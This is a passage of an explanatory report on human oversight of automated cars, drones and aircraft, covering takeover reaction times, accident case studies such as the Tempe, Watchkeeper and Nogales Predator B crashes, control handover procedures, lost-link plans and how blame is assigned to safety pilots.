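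During take-off and landing, the pilots held a hand over the switch that disengages the autonomous system. They relaxed it in cruise and while taxiing. In flight, they were therefore ready to act fastest when they had the least height, and so the least time, to recover. After take-off they stayed ready until the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure.

Wang and colleagues explain this behaviour with two curves, one for how much the pilot trusts the system and one for how much trust the situation requires. A pilot takes over when the required trust exceeds the pilot's actual trust. The required trust rises during the take-off run, falls once the aircraft is established in the climb, and peaks at landing. In cruise, the pilot's trust slowly grows, because the system kept to its path more accurately than the pilots did and gave a smoother ride.

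Some takeovers had little to do with danger. Pilots sometimes taxied by hand because the system accelerated and braked too gently for them. In tests that rocked the aircraft back and forth to measure its stability, they accepted larger and faster movements when flying it themselves than when the system flew, although they knew the system had finer control. A sudden drop of the nose just after take-off also alarmed them, even when it was safe.

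The pilots rated their trust in the system only after the flights, on a scale from 0 to 1, while looking at cockpit video and flight data. They based these ratings partly on disengagements and cautious body language, which trust is supposed to explain. If a pilot rates trust as low because the video shows a hand hovering over a switch, the rating can't show that low trust put the hand there. The pilot may just as well have been following a habit or a procedure.

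The ratings also can't show that trust grew during cruise, or that pilots who trusted the system more were slower to catch its mistakes. Wang and colleagues discuss normal flights and give no reaction times. The hand positions are stronger evidence because they are visible on video, but there were only two pilots, and a hand near the switch doesn't prove that the pilot was paying attention.

### How quickly people take over

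Researchers have measured reaction times far more often in cars than in aircraft. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else, then signals the participant to take over. Researchers usually measure takeover time from that signal to the participant's first deliberate movement, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

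*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, which found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another analysis covered 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, for which Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. If those were mostly test drivers who were already watching the road, that would help explain the shorter time.

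The driver in Tempe turned the wheel about one second after looking up, which is close to that average, but she looked up far too late.

Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which an average doesn't show. In one study that the review lists, young drivers who had been reading took over in 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal curve, as such data often do, about one driver in 20 would have taken more than seven seconds. The situation wasn't urgent, so some drivers may have taken their time.

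Traffic also slows people down. In another study in the review, young drivers without a side task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, presumably because heavy traffic gave them more to check before acting. Remote pilots in NASA's simulation of several drones took 9 to 11 seconds after the most urgent alerts. They had to work out a new course and send it to the drone, whereas a driver can often just brake.

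Drivers who are warned earlier have more time to take over, but they also take longer to do it. According to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), earlier research found that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover. If the warning comes very early, drivers who see no danger may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, instead of using one fixed time for everyone.

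These experiments have a serious limitation as evidence about safety pilots, because the car tells the participant when to take over. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the car asked each participant to take over nine times, each time seven seconds before a collision and only 30 to 60 seconds after it had begun driving itself. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) analysed data from 37 people, who had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over and could see a countdown.

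The 2026 experiments still prompt people to take over. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling* tested warnings of 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before roadworks, with several distracting tasks. *When Context Dominates* (2026) varied the type of hazard and the participants' mental load, and used a spoken prompt or a sound. Designs like these are good for measuring how long people take to decide and act, but they almost remove the time needed to notice a problem, which contributed most to the Tempe crash. Participants are also unlikely to become complacent if they have to take over every minute or two. The measured times are best treated as the minimum a safety pilot would need for a fault that gives no warning.

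The shore-control experiment with 32 people comes closer to a safety pilot's job. Each participant faced one emergency that the automation detected and another that they had to detect themselves, with either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it. People performed worse when they had only 20 seconds, when they had to watch three vessels instead of one, and when they had no software to help them decide. Neither the trained navigators nor the experienced video gamers did better overall.

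In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five people took control of a real vessel, the small experimental ferry milliAmpere1 in Norway, from a control station on shore. They were to imagine being responsible for ten ferries, one of which had a problem. The trial was designed to improve the control station through interviews, so it can't establish how fast people respond. The participants also didn't have to find the problem ferry among the ten.

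### Stepping in when the machine was right

A safety pilot can also take over from a machine that would have acted correctly. The British Army lost a £6 million drone this way on 13 June 2018. Watchkeeper WK050 was landing by itself at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, when it touched down too far along the runway and veered to the right. Its computer failed to register that it had landed, so near the end of the runway it broke off the landing and climbed away. At about 12 metres, the pilot on the ground cut the engine. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree.

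A Ministry of Defence drone crashed into a tree near Aberporth after its crew cut the engine. The BBC's *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* quotes the redacted accident report (Ministry of Defence, 2019) as concluding that pressing the engine cut "was the cause of the accident". If the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its climb and they could have sent it round for another approach.

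While the drone was on the runway, cutting the engine would have been a sensible way to stop it, because it had landed long, swerved and was running out of tarmac. The pilot may have decided to do this just before the drone took off again, in which case the situation had changed by the time the crew acted. The software had made the first mistake by failing to detect the landing, but it was recovering.

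The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes two earlier accidents in which crews crashed Watchkeepers by overriding them. In 2014 a crew used an override to make sure a drone landed before a storm reached it, and the drone crashed. Another, WK006, hit the runway with its nose 35 degrees down. As the headline suggests, the software was also at fault in both crashes, so they are less clear examples of people spoiling a good landing.

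The harm from a needless takeover depends on what the override does. Suppose the automation makes a dangerous mistake on one landing in 1,000. A safety pilot catches nine in ten of these mistakes, but also takes over on 1% of the landings that would have gone well. Over 1,000 landings, the pilot prevents 0.9 crashes on average and takes over needlessly about ten times. Those ten takeovers do almost no harm if the pilot lands the aircraft by hand, but they cause about ten crashes if the override cuts the engine just above the ground.

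A takeover that leaves the aircraft flyable is therefore much safer to use early. *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* describes a takeover that worked. An uncrewed aircraft was circling near Lydd Airport in southern England before landing when both engines stopped, probably because of a data error on board. The aircraft could still glide to the runway, and a pilot on the ground, who was standing by and could see it, took control and landed it safely.

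### Crews, shifts and cameras

A second person in the vehicle may catch what the first misses. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car and had the passenger watch the road as well as record events. The passenger normally can't brake, however, so the driver has to hear a shouted warning and react in time. In Tempe, where only two to four seconds were available, that might have taken too long. A passenger would have helped more before then, because few people would watch television at the wheel next to a colleague whose job is to watch the road.

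Two people may supervise little better than one if each assumes that the other is watching. Pairs work best if they have separate duties, such as one watching outside and the other watching the instruments, and if both can take control, as they can in many light aircraft.

Limits on working hours deal with tiredness more than boredom. Before the crash, Uber allowed its drivers up to ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half. Afterwards it allowed up to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two, and trained staff to manage fatigue. These limits are sensible, but they wouldn't have prevented the crash, which happened 39 minutes into the drive to a driver who showed no sign of fatigue. If Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is roughly right, two people who swap seats every 20 or 30 minutes should watch better than one who works a short shift.

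On long flights, such as the Caravan's journeys to and from Hawaii, the safety pilot is most tired at the landing, when they may have only seconds to act. For most of the flight, the aircraft is high enough to give the pilot minutes to deal with many faults. A company should therefore let the safety pilot rest during the cruise, while someone else keeps watch, and return well before the descent.

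Cameras can check whether a safety driver is looking at the road. Uber's newer system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. If the chime came after three seconds, the driver in Tempe would have heard it about three seconds before impact. By the NTSB's estimate, she would have had to brake within the next second to stop in time. But she had looked down 23 times in the previous three minutes, seven times for at least three seconds, so the system could have alerted her supervisor well before the car reached the pedestrian.

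Where a person looks is an imperfect measure of attention. In the study by Agbeyibor and colleagues, volunteers with an automatic backup looked at their control station as much as the others did, yet seemed to know less about their surroundings. Gaze is also harder to judge in a cockpit than in a car, because a safety pilot has good reasons to look at the instruments, the engine display and the sky to either side, so an alarm that went off whenever the pilot looked away from the windscreen would soon be a nuisance.

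### Agreed limits and practice

If the crew agree before the flight when to take over, they have less to decide during it. In the example of the sinking aircraft, cutting the decision time from 1.5 seconds to half a second would save three metres of height. NASA and Sikorsky similarly set distances at which the crews in their helicopter tests had to break off. The limit has to leave enough time for the slowest likely response, including the aircraft's. Uber's rule of waiting until a collision was imminent used up most of the time available to respond.

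Agreed limits can also stop people stepping in too readily. A rule against cutting the engine once a drone is climbing would have saved WK050. But it could be a bad rule if the drone were climbing out of control towards people, and in WK050's case there was a school sports day less than a mile away. Crews would need a second limit for that situation, such as a boundary the drone must not cross. If a limit is too tight, pilots keep taking over and engineers can't find out whether the system would have coped.

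Practice can make the response faster and keep skills fresh. Uber's drivers had three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises in which dummies stepped out in front of the car. The driver in Tempe had completed this training and later refresher classes, and she told investigators that she routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks while the car drove itself. Such training and experience don't help a driver who is looking at a phone.

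Injecting faults during normal operation gives safety pilots a reason to keep watching. An instructor, or a program the pilot knows about but can't predict, occasionally makes the aircraft drift off course or show a false reading for the pilot to catch. If people miss failures because failures are rare, making them less rare should help. The company could also measure how many faults its pilots miss and how often they take over when nothing is wrong. The takeover experiments give some idea of what to expect, since a driver who has had nine takeovers in a session is in much the same position as a pilot who has been given injected faults.

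Such exercises can be dangerous near the ground, where a missed fault might cause a real crash, so they should take place at a safe height or in a simulator. Pilots may also learn to recognise the artificial faults but still miss others. Varying the faults helps, but engineers can inject only the failures they have thought of.

Even a simple rehearsal can expose problems. CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, describes a drone test in which the software commanded too much throttle and the crew could not end the flight promptly. The briefing had not prepared them well enough for an emergency, and the software was designed to ignore termination commands from the remote pilot's main controller during automatic flight, although the backup controller worked. If the crew had practised the emergency on the ground in automatic mode, they would probably have discovered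 which controller to use.

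## Handing over control

In an emergency, a crew may have to work out which controller to use and change how it controls the aircraft without having prepared. Most changes of control are easier because the people involved expect them and can agree on how to make them.

A handover is an agreed transfer of control or supervision from one person or station to another. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, uses the word more narrowly. *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (Shively, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015), a paper for an ICAO panel, uses the definition in ICAO's manual on remotely piloted aircraft, in which a handover passes control "from one remote pilot station to another". This definition excludes a shift change at a single station, although the new pilot there can misunderstand the situation just as badly.

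The risks depend on what changes:

- When one shift relieves another at the same station, only the person changes. The controls stay as they were, but the new pilot may not know everything the old one knew.
- When control moves between stations, the equipment changes, and usually the person does too. If the new station's controls are in different positions, the aircraft may receive a command that nobody meant to send.
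- When control moves between the ground and the cockpit, the new pilot may also lack information that the old one had, such as the view outside.
- When the link fails or a pilot falls ill, control may have to move without anyone's agreement. This isn't strictly a handover, and somebody has to decide beforehand what will happen.

Long flights make handovers unavoidable because crews tire before the flight ends. In *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, a review for the US Air Force, Tvaryanas (2006) adds that distance can also make them necessary. Satellite links may delay commands by a second or more, so for some military drones, a crew near the runway flies take-off and landing by hand and a distant crew supervises the rest of the flight. Tvaryanas also suggests handing a damaged drone to a team that specialises in emergencies.

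### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On the evening of 24 April 2006, a Predator B drone took off from Libby Army Airfield in Arizona to patrol the Mexican border. It belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) explains how the drone crashed early the next morning after its pilot switched from one console to another.

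The control station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot flew the drone from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. Both had the same levers, but one lever did a different job at each console. At the pilot's console, moving it forward opened the engine's fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve. At the camera console, it adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, which locked the iris. If the camera console took over the flying with the lever still in the middle, the engine would stop.

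The pilot had relieved a colleague at 3 a.m. after a normal briefing. Later, his lower screen went blank, then came back with frozen data. He decided to move to the second console, and the agent left the station. The checklist for switching had five items. The first two were to turn on the stability system and set the ignition, and the other three were to match the levers to those on the first console. The pilot said he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. He checked the stability system and the ignition but didn't match the levers.

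The pilot switched consoles at 3:32:57, with the fuel lever in the stop position. An engine warning appeared on a lower screen four seconds later. A tone sounded too, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant they had lost the satellite link. The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but didn't know why.

The pilot wrongly concluded that the second console had frozen as well. He and the technician switched off the ground transmitter so that the drone would follow its lost-link plan and climb to 15,000 feet. This would have been reasonable if he had been right. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, concludes that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised that it had stopped. By switching off the transmitter, the crew gave up their main means of restarting it.

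The satellite link couldn't replace it. Without the engine, the drone was running on its battery, and it had shut down the satellite equipment to save power. It had also shut down its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. The station lost all data from the drone at 3:35:03, just over two minutes after the switch.

The pilot had telephoned his former instructor, who was in a building across the airfield. The instructor arrived shortly after the technician turned off the transmitter, and saw that the controls were in the wrong position. By then the drone had glided too low for the station's radio to reach it. It hit a hillside at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house, but injured nobody.

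The NTSB named the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station as probable causes. CBP had allowed this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the room. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training had left out the modules on handovers, both on the ground and in the air.

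The NTSB also blamed poor maintenance and weak oversight. In its letter to CBP, it counted nine console lockups in the three months before the crash, including two on the day of the flight. To clear the last one, the technician had swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. The NTSB points out that swapping cards may simply move a fault to the backup.

The statement of probable cause puts the pilot first, but the recommendations give more weight to the design. The first is for CBP to make General Atomics modify the system so that nobody can shut down the engine by accident. This seems the better emphasis. In July 2004 the engine of an Altair, a very similar drone, had also stopped after a switch between consoles, though its crew restarted it. General Atomics therefore had a warning 21 months before the Nogales crash. *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*,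 by Hobbs and Shively, describes a NASA programme to write guidelines for control stations and notes that existing cockpit rules might have prevented some of the faults in these stations.

A change proposed after the crash would block the transfer of control between consoles if their levers didn't match. When the NTSB wrote to CBP in October 2007, it was still waiting for design details and could not judge whether the change would work.

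### Other drones lost during a transfer

Military crews had made similar mistakes. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review of American military records for the FAA, describes drones that needed two kinds of pilot. An outside pilot stood by the runway and flew the take-off and landing by eye, with a hand-held controller. An inside pilot at a console set the heading, height and speed for the rest of the flight.

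Williams counted outside pilots' errors at take-off and landing, but did not count transfers of control separately. Human factors played a part in 15 of 32 accidents with the Army's Hunter drone. Seven of those 15 involved an outside pilot's error on landing, and three involved one on take-off. Flying by eye is difficult partly because left and right on the controller are reversed from the pilot's viewpoint when the drone faces the pilot.

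Four of the accidents that Williams describes did happen during or soon after a transfer:

- A maintenance worker switched off a Hunter's autopilot and forgot to switch it back on. The outside pilot didn't use the autopilot, so the take-off went normally. The inside pilot took over expecting it to hold the drone's height, and didn't notice the descent in time.
- During training, one outside pilot passed a Hunter to another, who did not finish checking the controller and missed a switch in the wrong position.
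- A crew told a damaged Shadow drone on the ground to stop its engine, but its broken antenna prevented it from receiving the command. The command stayed in the station's software. When the crew took control of a second Shadow, which was coming in to land, the station sent the command to that one, and it crashed.
- A Predator crew carried out the steps of a handover in the wrong order and turned off the engine and the stability system. The drone dived into the ground.

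These four are among 28 accidents that Williams linked to human factors on the Hunter, Shadow and Predator. The true number may be higher, because many of the records were only a sentence long. The figures leave out successful transfers, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. The accidents happened in 2004 or earlier, and newer control stations may lack some of the features that led to mistakes.

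Williams's later review, *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (2006), finds problems with transfers of control in almost every type of drone. In most of these cases, the crew taking over did not know how the system was set. Preparing for a handover can also distract the crew that still has control. In June 2003, Helios, an experimental high-altitude drone, broke up in turbulence. About ten minutes earlier, its pilot had been preparing a handover along with several other tasks, and the accident report listed the pilot's workload as a contributing factor.

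### A handover step by step

Cerreta, Bruner and Snyder (2017), in *A10 – Human Factors Considerations of UAS Procedures and Control Stations*, recommend a procedure for handovers between stations. The FAA sponsored the research but has not adopted it as policy. Together with ordinary cockpit practice and the lessons of these accidents, it suggests seven steps:

1. The outgoing pilot briefs the new one on the aircraft's condition, fuel, height, speed and heading, its clearances from air traffic control, anything unusual, and the lost-link plan. Without a briefing, the new pilot might climb to a height that controllers have given to another aircraft.
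2. The pilots match the new station's controls to the old one's. This would have prevented the Nogales crash. They should also clear any commands still waiting in the software, like the one that stopped the second Shadow.
3. The new pilot confirms that the station has a reliable link to the right aircraft. Otherwise the outgoing pilot may give up control to somebody who can't reach it.
4. The outgoing pilot announces the transfer aloud, for example with "you have control". This fixes the moment of transfer, so that the two pilots don't send conflicting commands.
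5. The new pilot acknowledges it with "I have control". The outgoing pilot keeps flying until then, so a missed call doesn't leave the aircraft with nobody in charge.
6. The new pilot sends a harmless command, such as a small change of heading, and checks both the response and the engine readings. A station may be receiving data from an aircraft that isn't obeying its commands.
7. The outgoing pilot stays at the console, ready to take the aircraft back, until the new pilot is satisfied that everything works.

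A briefing can include only what the outgoing pilot knows. In the first Hunter accident, the outside pilot could not have warned the inside pilot that the autopilot was off without knowing it. The new pilot therefore has to check the important settings as well as listen to the briefing.

Matching controls by hand is the step that most needs design support. Williams suggests linking the stations so that the receiving station automatically copies the sending station's settings. This would prevent many slips, but a faulty console could pass on faulty settings, and a lever that stays where someone left it may still not match the software's setting. Blocking the transfer until the settings match avoids copying a fault, but it needs an exception for emergencies, when the sending console may have failed and nobody can tell what its settings were.

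The last step may conflict with ICAO's manual, which permits only one station to control an aircraft at a time. Shively and colleagues point out that this seems to rule out an overlap in which the old station keeps control until the new one is confirmed to work. Cerreta and colleagues recommend keeping the old station linked as a backup where possible. It is possible to follow both the manual and this recommendation if the aircraft stays in contact with both stations but accepts commands from only one. The pilot at the old station can then monitor the aircraft and take it back if necessary, but cannot interfere by accident.

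An aircraft that accepts commands from only one station needs a way to change stations when that station fails. If the old station has to release control first, a frozen console could block the handover indefinitely, but if the new station can simply take control, someone could do so by mistake. One solution is to require a release in normal use, but let the new station take control if the old one has sent nothing valid for a set time.

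Cerreta and colleagues tested their procedures over three days on two Army control stations connected to simulated drones. A trial like this is good for finding missing steps, but it can't measure how many accidents the procedures would prevent.

A safety pilot who has to act within two seconds can't wait for a briefing, so they should take the controls first and then announce it. The remote pilot should stop sending commands. Giving control back is rarely urgent, so the crew can follow all seven steps.

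### The first minutes after taking over

A pilot taking over an aircraft can have control before fully understanding the situation. Tvaryanas found no direct studies of this among drone pilots and relied mainly on research into air traffic controllers. In a 1959 experiment, controllers did markedly worse in their first five minutes after taking over. Working alongside the previous controller beforehand, or watching and listening to the traffic, roughly halved this drop.

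Another study that Tvaryanas cites found that controllers made errors most often in their first 15 minutes, and made nearly half of all their errors in the first 30. The second figure doesn't by itself show that errors were more frequent early on. If errors were spread evenly, about half would fall in the first 30 minutes of a one-hour session, and a quarter in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour session. Air Force records also suggested that Predator pilots had more accidents early in their duty period.

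A company therefore has to weigh tiredness against the number of handovers. Suppose a flight lasts 20 hours and each new pilot performs poorly for the first five minutes. Two-hour stints require nine handovers, or 45 minutes of poorer performance, while four-hour stints require four, or 20 minutes. But a pilot in the fourth hour of a quiet flight may no longer be watching closely. In one study, Army drone crews preferred longer stints because they felt more aware of what was happening, but crews on long night flights were worse at finding targets and reacted more slowly.

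Overlapping the pilots' shifts is probably the best compromise. If the new pilot watches for ten minutes before taking over, the company can change pilots often without putting someone unprepared in control. Two safety pilots in the same cockpit already overlap, because the off-duty pilot can follow the flight before they swap. Crews should also avoid handing over just before a landing or in bad weather, when they have the least time to recover from a misunderstanding.

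### Crews that cannot see each other

Two pilots who share an aircraft from different places have to coordinate throughout the flight, not only when they hand over control. NASA studied this while investigating whether an airliner could fly with one pilot aboard and another person helping from the ground. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, summarises the experiments. In the first, ten two-pilot crews flew simulated flights both side by side and from separate stations. Each time, a problem forced them to divert to another airport.

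Separation made the crews less certain about which of them was flying, whether the other was changing a setting, and whether the other had finished a task. In a shared cockpit, a pilot can see a colleague turn the altitude knob and acknowledge it with a nod. The separated pilots had to describe such actions aloud, which took a lot of talking over the radio, and they sometimes forgot to acknowledge them.

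Battiste and colleagues describe the pilots' uncertainty but do not report whether it led to more mistakes. The crews had presumably spent their careers sitting next to each other, so practice at working apart might reduce the uncertainty. Even so, the experiment suggests that a separated crew needs a constant reminder of who is doing what, in addition to saying "I have control" when control passes.

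NASA's second experiment, with 18 crews, used displays that listed each pilot's responsibilities as a reminder. The captain stayed in the cockpit and the first officer worked at a ground station. The two could also share charts and see each other on video. With the responsibility displays, they talked more, shared more of the information they needed for decisions, and responded to each other better.

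The person on the ground also had to steer other flights around bad weather. When the captain asked for help, that person concentrated on the captain's aircraft and stopped rerouting the others. NASA concluded that anyone helping an aircraft in trouble should first hand over the rest of their flights. One emergency therefore causes several more handovers when the ground staff are busiest.

The third experiment, with 35 airline pilots, compared two ways of providing this help. In one, the person who had been following the flight stayed with it and handed off their other flights. In the other, a specialist who had never seen the flight was given it with little more than a message that it needed help. NASA found no difference in performance and suggested that good displays let the specialist catch up quickly. This is encouraging, given how poorly controllers perform just after taking over. But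 one experiment that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none, and the specialists were helping a pilot who could still fly the aircraft.

### When the pilot cannot agree

A lone airline pilot who collapses can't brief a replacement, say "you have control" or acknowledge anything. Before a ground pilot can take over, someone or something else has to decide that the pilot on board can no longer fly.

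Leaving the ground pilot alone to decide whether to take control is risky, because the pilot on board may be silent for many reasons, for example a faulty radio or a trip to the toilet. Cabin crew could check, but they would need access to the locked cockpit, and opening the door on a false alarm weakens cockpit security. The aircraft can check more quickly by prompting the pilot to press a button.

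The aircraft should ask the pilot for a response before it takes control, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in 100,000, and a monitor wrongly suspects it on one flight in 1,000. If every alarm transferred control, there would be 100 mistaken takeovers for each real case. If the aircraft asked first, and a healthy pilot failed to respond once in 1,000 times, there would be one mistaken takeover for every ten real cases. This assumes that the cause of the false alarm doesn't also prevent a response. A pilot in the toilet would trigger the alarm and miss the question, so the real rate of mistaken takeovers would be higher.

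A mistaken takeover matters less if the pilot on board can cancel it. A pilot who returns to the seat, or whose headset had come unplugged, could press a button and resume flying. If a pilot is unresponsive, it is therefore sensible to ask, wait as long as the flight allows, and transfer control in a way the pilot can reverse.

A confused pilot is harder to deal with. A pilot short of oxygen may press the button correctly while flying towards a mountain, and may cancel any attempt to help. In today's airliners, a second pilot can notice slurred speech or odd decisions, argue, and take the controls. A ground pilot could see some of the odd decisions in the flight data but would have far less information.

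No rule about who has final control of an aircraft protects it from confused pilots, hijackers and attackers on the ground alike. If nobody in the cockpit can block a takeover from the ground, the ground pilot can rescue the aircraft from a confused pilot or a hijacker, but an attacker who gains access to the ground system can also seize it. Letting the cockpit always block a takeover prevents that attack, but it also lets a confused pilot or a hijacker keep the ground pilot out.

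Designers can make a hostile takeover less likely. The aircraft could accept commands only from stations that prove their identity with a cryptographic key. It could also require approval from two people in different places and its own evidence that the pilot isn't responding. Designers can also limit the damage by restricting the ground pilot to choosing a suitable airport, where the aircraft then lands itself. An attacker who got through every check could still disrupt the flight, but couldn't steer the aircraft into a building.

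This last design has another advantage. The link might fail while the pilot is unconscious, and the aircraft would then have to land without anyone's help. If it can't do that reliably, the passengers' lives depend on the link. If it can, it hardly needs a ground pilot to fly it, and the person on the ground would be more useful choosing the airport, talking to controllers and sending an ambulance.

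European regulators have been cautious about a more modest change, in which one of the two pilots on a long flight rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. A study for the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, concluded in 2025 that with current cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as keeping both on duty. Its concerns included incapacitation, tiredness, the loss of a colleague who checks for mistakes, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up, which makes for a poor handover even when the replacement is only a few steps away. Demonstrating the safety of single-pilot airliners would be harder still, because they would have no resting colleague to wake.

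### What an aircraft does on lost link

Radio links often drop for a moment, so an aircraft needs a rule for how long to wait before following its lost-link plan. Shively and colleagues suggest that the wait might be short near a busy airport and longer over an ocean. They also pass on reports that some pilots, tired of false alarms, set the wait so long that the plan would never start. A long wait keeps the flight predictable during short breaks, but it also keeps the aircraft on its old course if the link has really failed.

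The simplest plan for a lost control link is to continue along the route. Controllers then know where the aircraft is going, but it may fly further from the antenna that could restore the link. Climbing or turning back may restore contact sooner, but it surprises controllers unless they know the plan. Until the plan starts, the aircraft follows its last command, so the remote pilot should never send a command that is safe only if another follows it. For example, a turn towards a mountain is dangerous if the pilot needs a second command to turn the aircraft away.

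The Predator B's lost-link plan began with a turn to a preset heading and a climb at full power for 51 seconds. The drone skipped the climb if it was already near or above its lost-link height. It then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away and around a series of waypoints. It couldn't land by itself, so if nobody restored the link, it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed. A contractor had chosen the waypoints from a website's satellite pictures, some of which were one to three years old, and CBP checked the waypoints on the same website. The NTSB asked CBP to choose routes that put fewer people at risk and to give the drone a safe area to crash in.

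A plan can also go out of date during a flight. Before the Nogales flight, the pilot who set up the mission entered an initial lost-link height of 9,000 feet. The drone later patrolled at about 15,000 feet, in airspace the FAA had restricted for it between 14,000 and 16,000 feet. If nobody had updated the setting, switching off the transmitter could have sent even a working drone down out of that airspace.

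Air traffic controllers had to guess where the drone was going after it lost its link, because the crew did not tell them which lost-link plan was active. They expected it to follow the route it had flown on earlier lost-link flights, but US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had changed some of its plans without telling them. Controllers closed the airspace below 15,000 feet, but neither they nor the pilot declared an emergency. Cerreta and colleagues recommend that an aircraft send a special transponder code when it loses its link, and that the remote pilot tell controllers the aircraft's last position, height and heading, and where it will go next.

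If one aircraft loses its link, its remote pilot can still call the controller. If a shared radio station or satellite fails, many aircraft may start their lost-link plans at the same time, and their remote pilots may all call the same controllers. Plans that are each safe on their own could then send several aircraft to the same waypoint.

A safety pilot on board makes the lost-link plan much simpler. The aircraft can continue along its route and alert the safety pilot, who can talk to controllers, avoid bad weather and land by hand if necessary. The plan no longer needs to include a crash site. In a test, the safety pilot may still let the aircraft carry out its full lost-link plan while there is enough height to recover.

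An aircraft that has lost its link may seem to be flying normally, so without the cockpit alert, the safety pilot could still believe that the remote pilot was talking to controllers. On an aircraft like the J208, whose remote pilot is normally in command, the crew also have to agree before take-off that the safety pilot makes the decisions while the link is down.

The crew should treat the return of the link as a new handover. Suppose a remote pilot sends a new route just as the link fails, and the safety pilot then begins an approach to a nearby airport. If the station resends the route when the link returns, the aircraft could turn away from the runway during the approach. The aircraft should therefore ignore the station's commands until the safety pilot has briefed the remote pilot and agreed to give control back.

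## Who is responsible

Agreeing who has the controls doesn't settle who is responsible if the aircraft crashes. People use the word "responsible" in at least four senses, and after one accident each sense may point to a different person:

- **An assigned task** is a job that an employer or a procedure gives to a particular person, such as watching for other traffic.
- **Final authority** is the power to decide when people disagree, along with the duty to answer for the whole flight. Aviation law gives it to the pilot in command.
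- **Legal liability** means that a court or regulator can make a person or company pay compensation, punish them or take away a licence.
- **Moral blame** is the criticism a person deserves for acting badly, whatever a court decides.

Suppose an airline gives a mechanic twice as much work as one person can do, and the mechanic leaves a bolt loose. The loose bolt forces an emergency landing that injures several passengers. The mechanic had the task of tightening the bolt, and the pilot in command had final authority over the flight. The airline will probably pay the passengers. Much of the moral blame may belong to a manager who was never near the aircraft but set the mechanic's workload.

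Accident investigators try to find out how to prevent the next accident. When the NTSB names a probable cause, it isn't deciding who is liable, and United States law keeps its reports out of civil trials for damages.

### The argument for blaming the safety pilot

After a crash, the case against a safety pilot can be very simple:

1. A person answers for harm that they could have prevented.
2. The safety pilot had an override.
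3. So the safety pilot answers for the harm.

The conclusion follows only if having an override means being able to prevent the harm. In the earlier example of an aircraft that suddenly sinks at 6 metres a second near the ground, the override worked, but the pilot had two seconds to take control and needed at least four. Many moral philosophers hold that people can only have a duty to do what is possible for them. If that is right, the pilot did nothing wrong by failing to prevent the crash.

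The first premise is also too broad, because other people could usually have prevented the same harm. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's managers could have kept a second person in the car. If being able to prevent harm is enough for blame, the managers are also to blame. Otherwise, the argument also needs the premise that the safety pilot had a particular duty to prevent this harm and a fair chance of doing so.

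Someone who wants to blame the safety pilot can reply that the duty to pay attention began earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road, but we blame the driver for drinking and then driving. Philosophers call this tracing because it traces blame back to an earlier choice. It fits the driver in Tempe fairly well, since she looked up too late to stop but had chosen to look down.

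Tracing blame back to an earlier choice doesn't work against a pilot who was watching closely but had only two seconds to react. It is also doubtful for a pilot whose attention drifts in the third hour of an uneventful flight. If Bainbridge was right that even motivated people can't keep an effective watch for much more than half an hour, the choice that mattered was the company's decision to schedule a three-hour watch. The pilot shares the blame if they knew about this limit and could have refused the shift or asked for relief. But the company normally knows more, because its engineers can calculate how long a pilot has to recover from each fault. A company that relies on a safety pilot to catch a fault should be able to show that an alert person would have time to do so.

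### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame whoever was nearest the controls, even if that person had little power over what happened. Elish bases this on several well-known accidents and their press coverage. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for researchers who study people at work, a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. This can happen unintentionally or by design.

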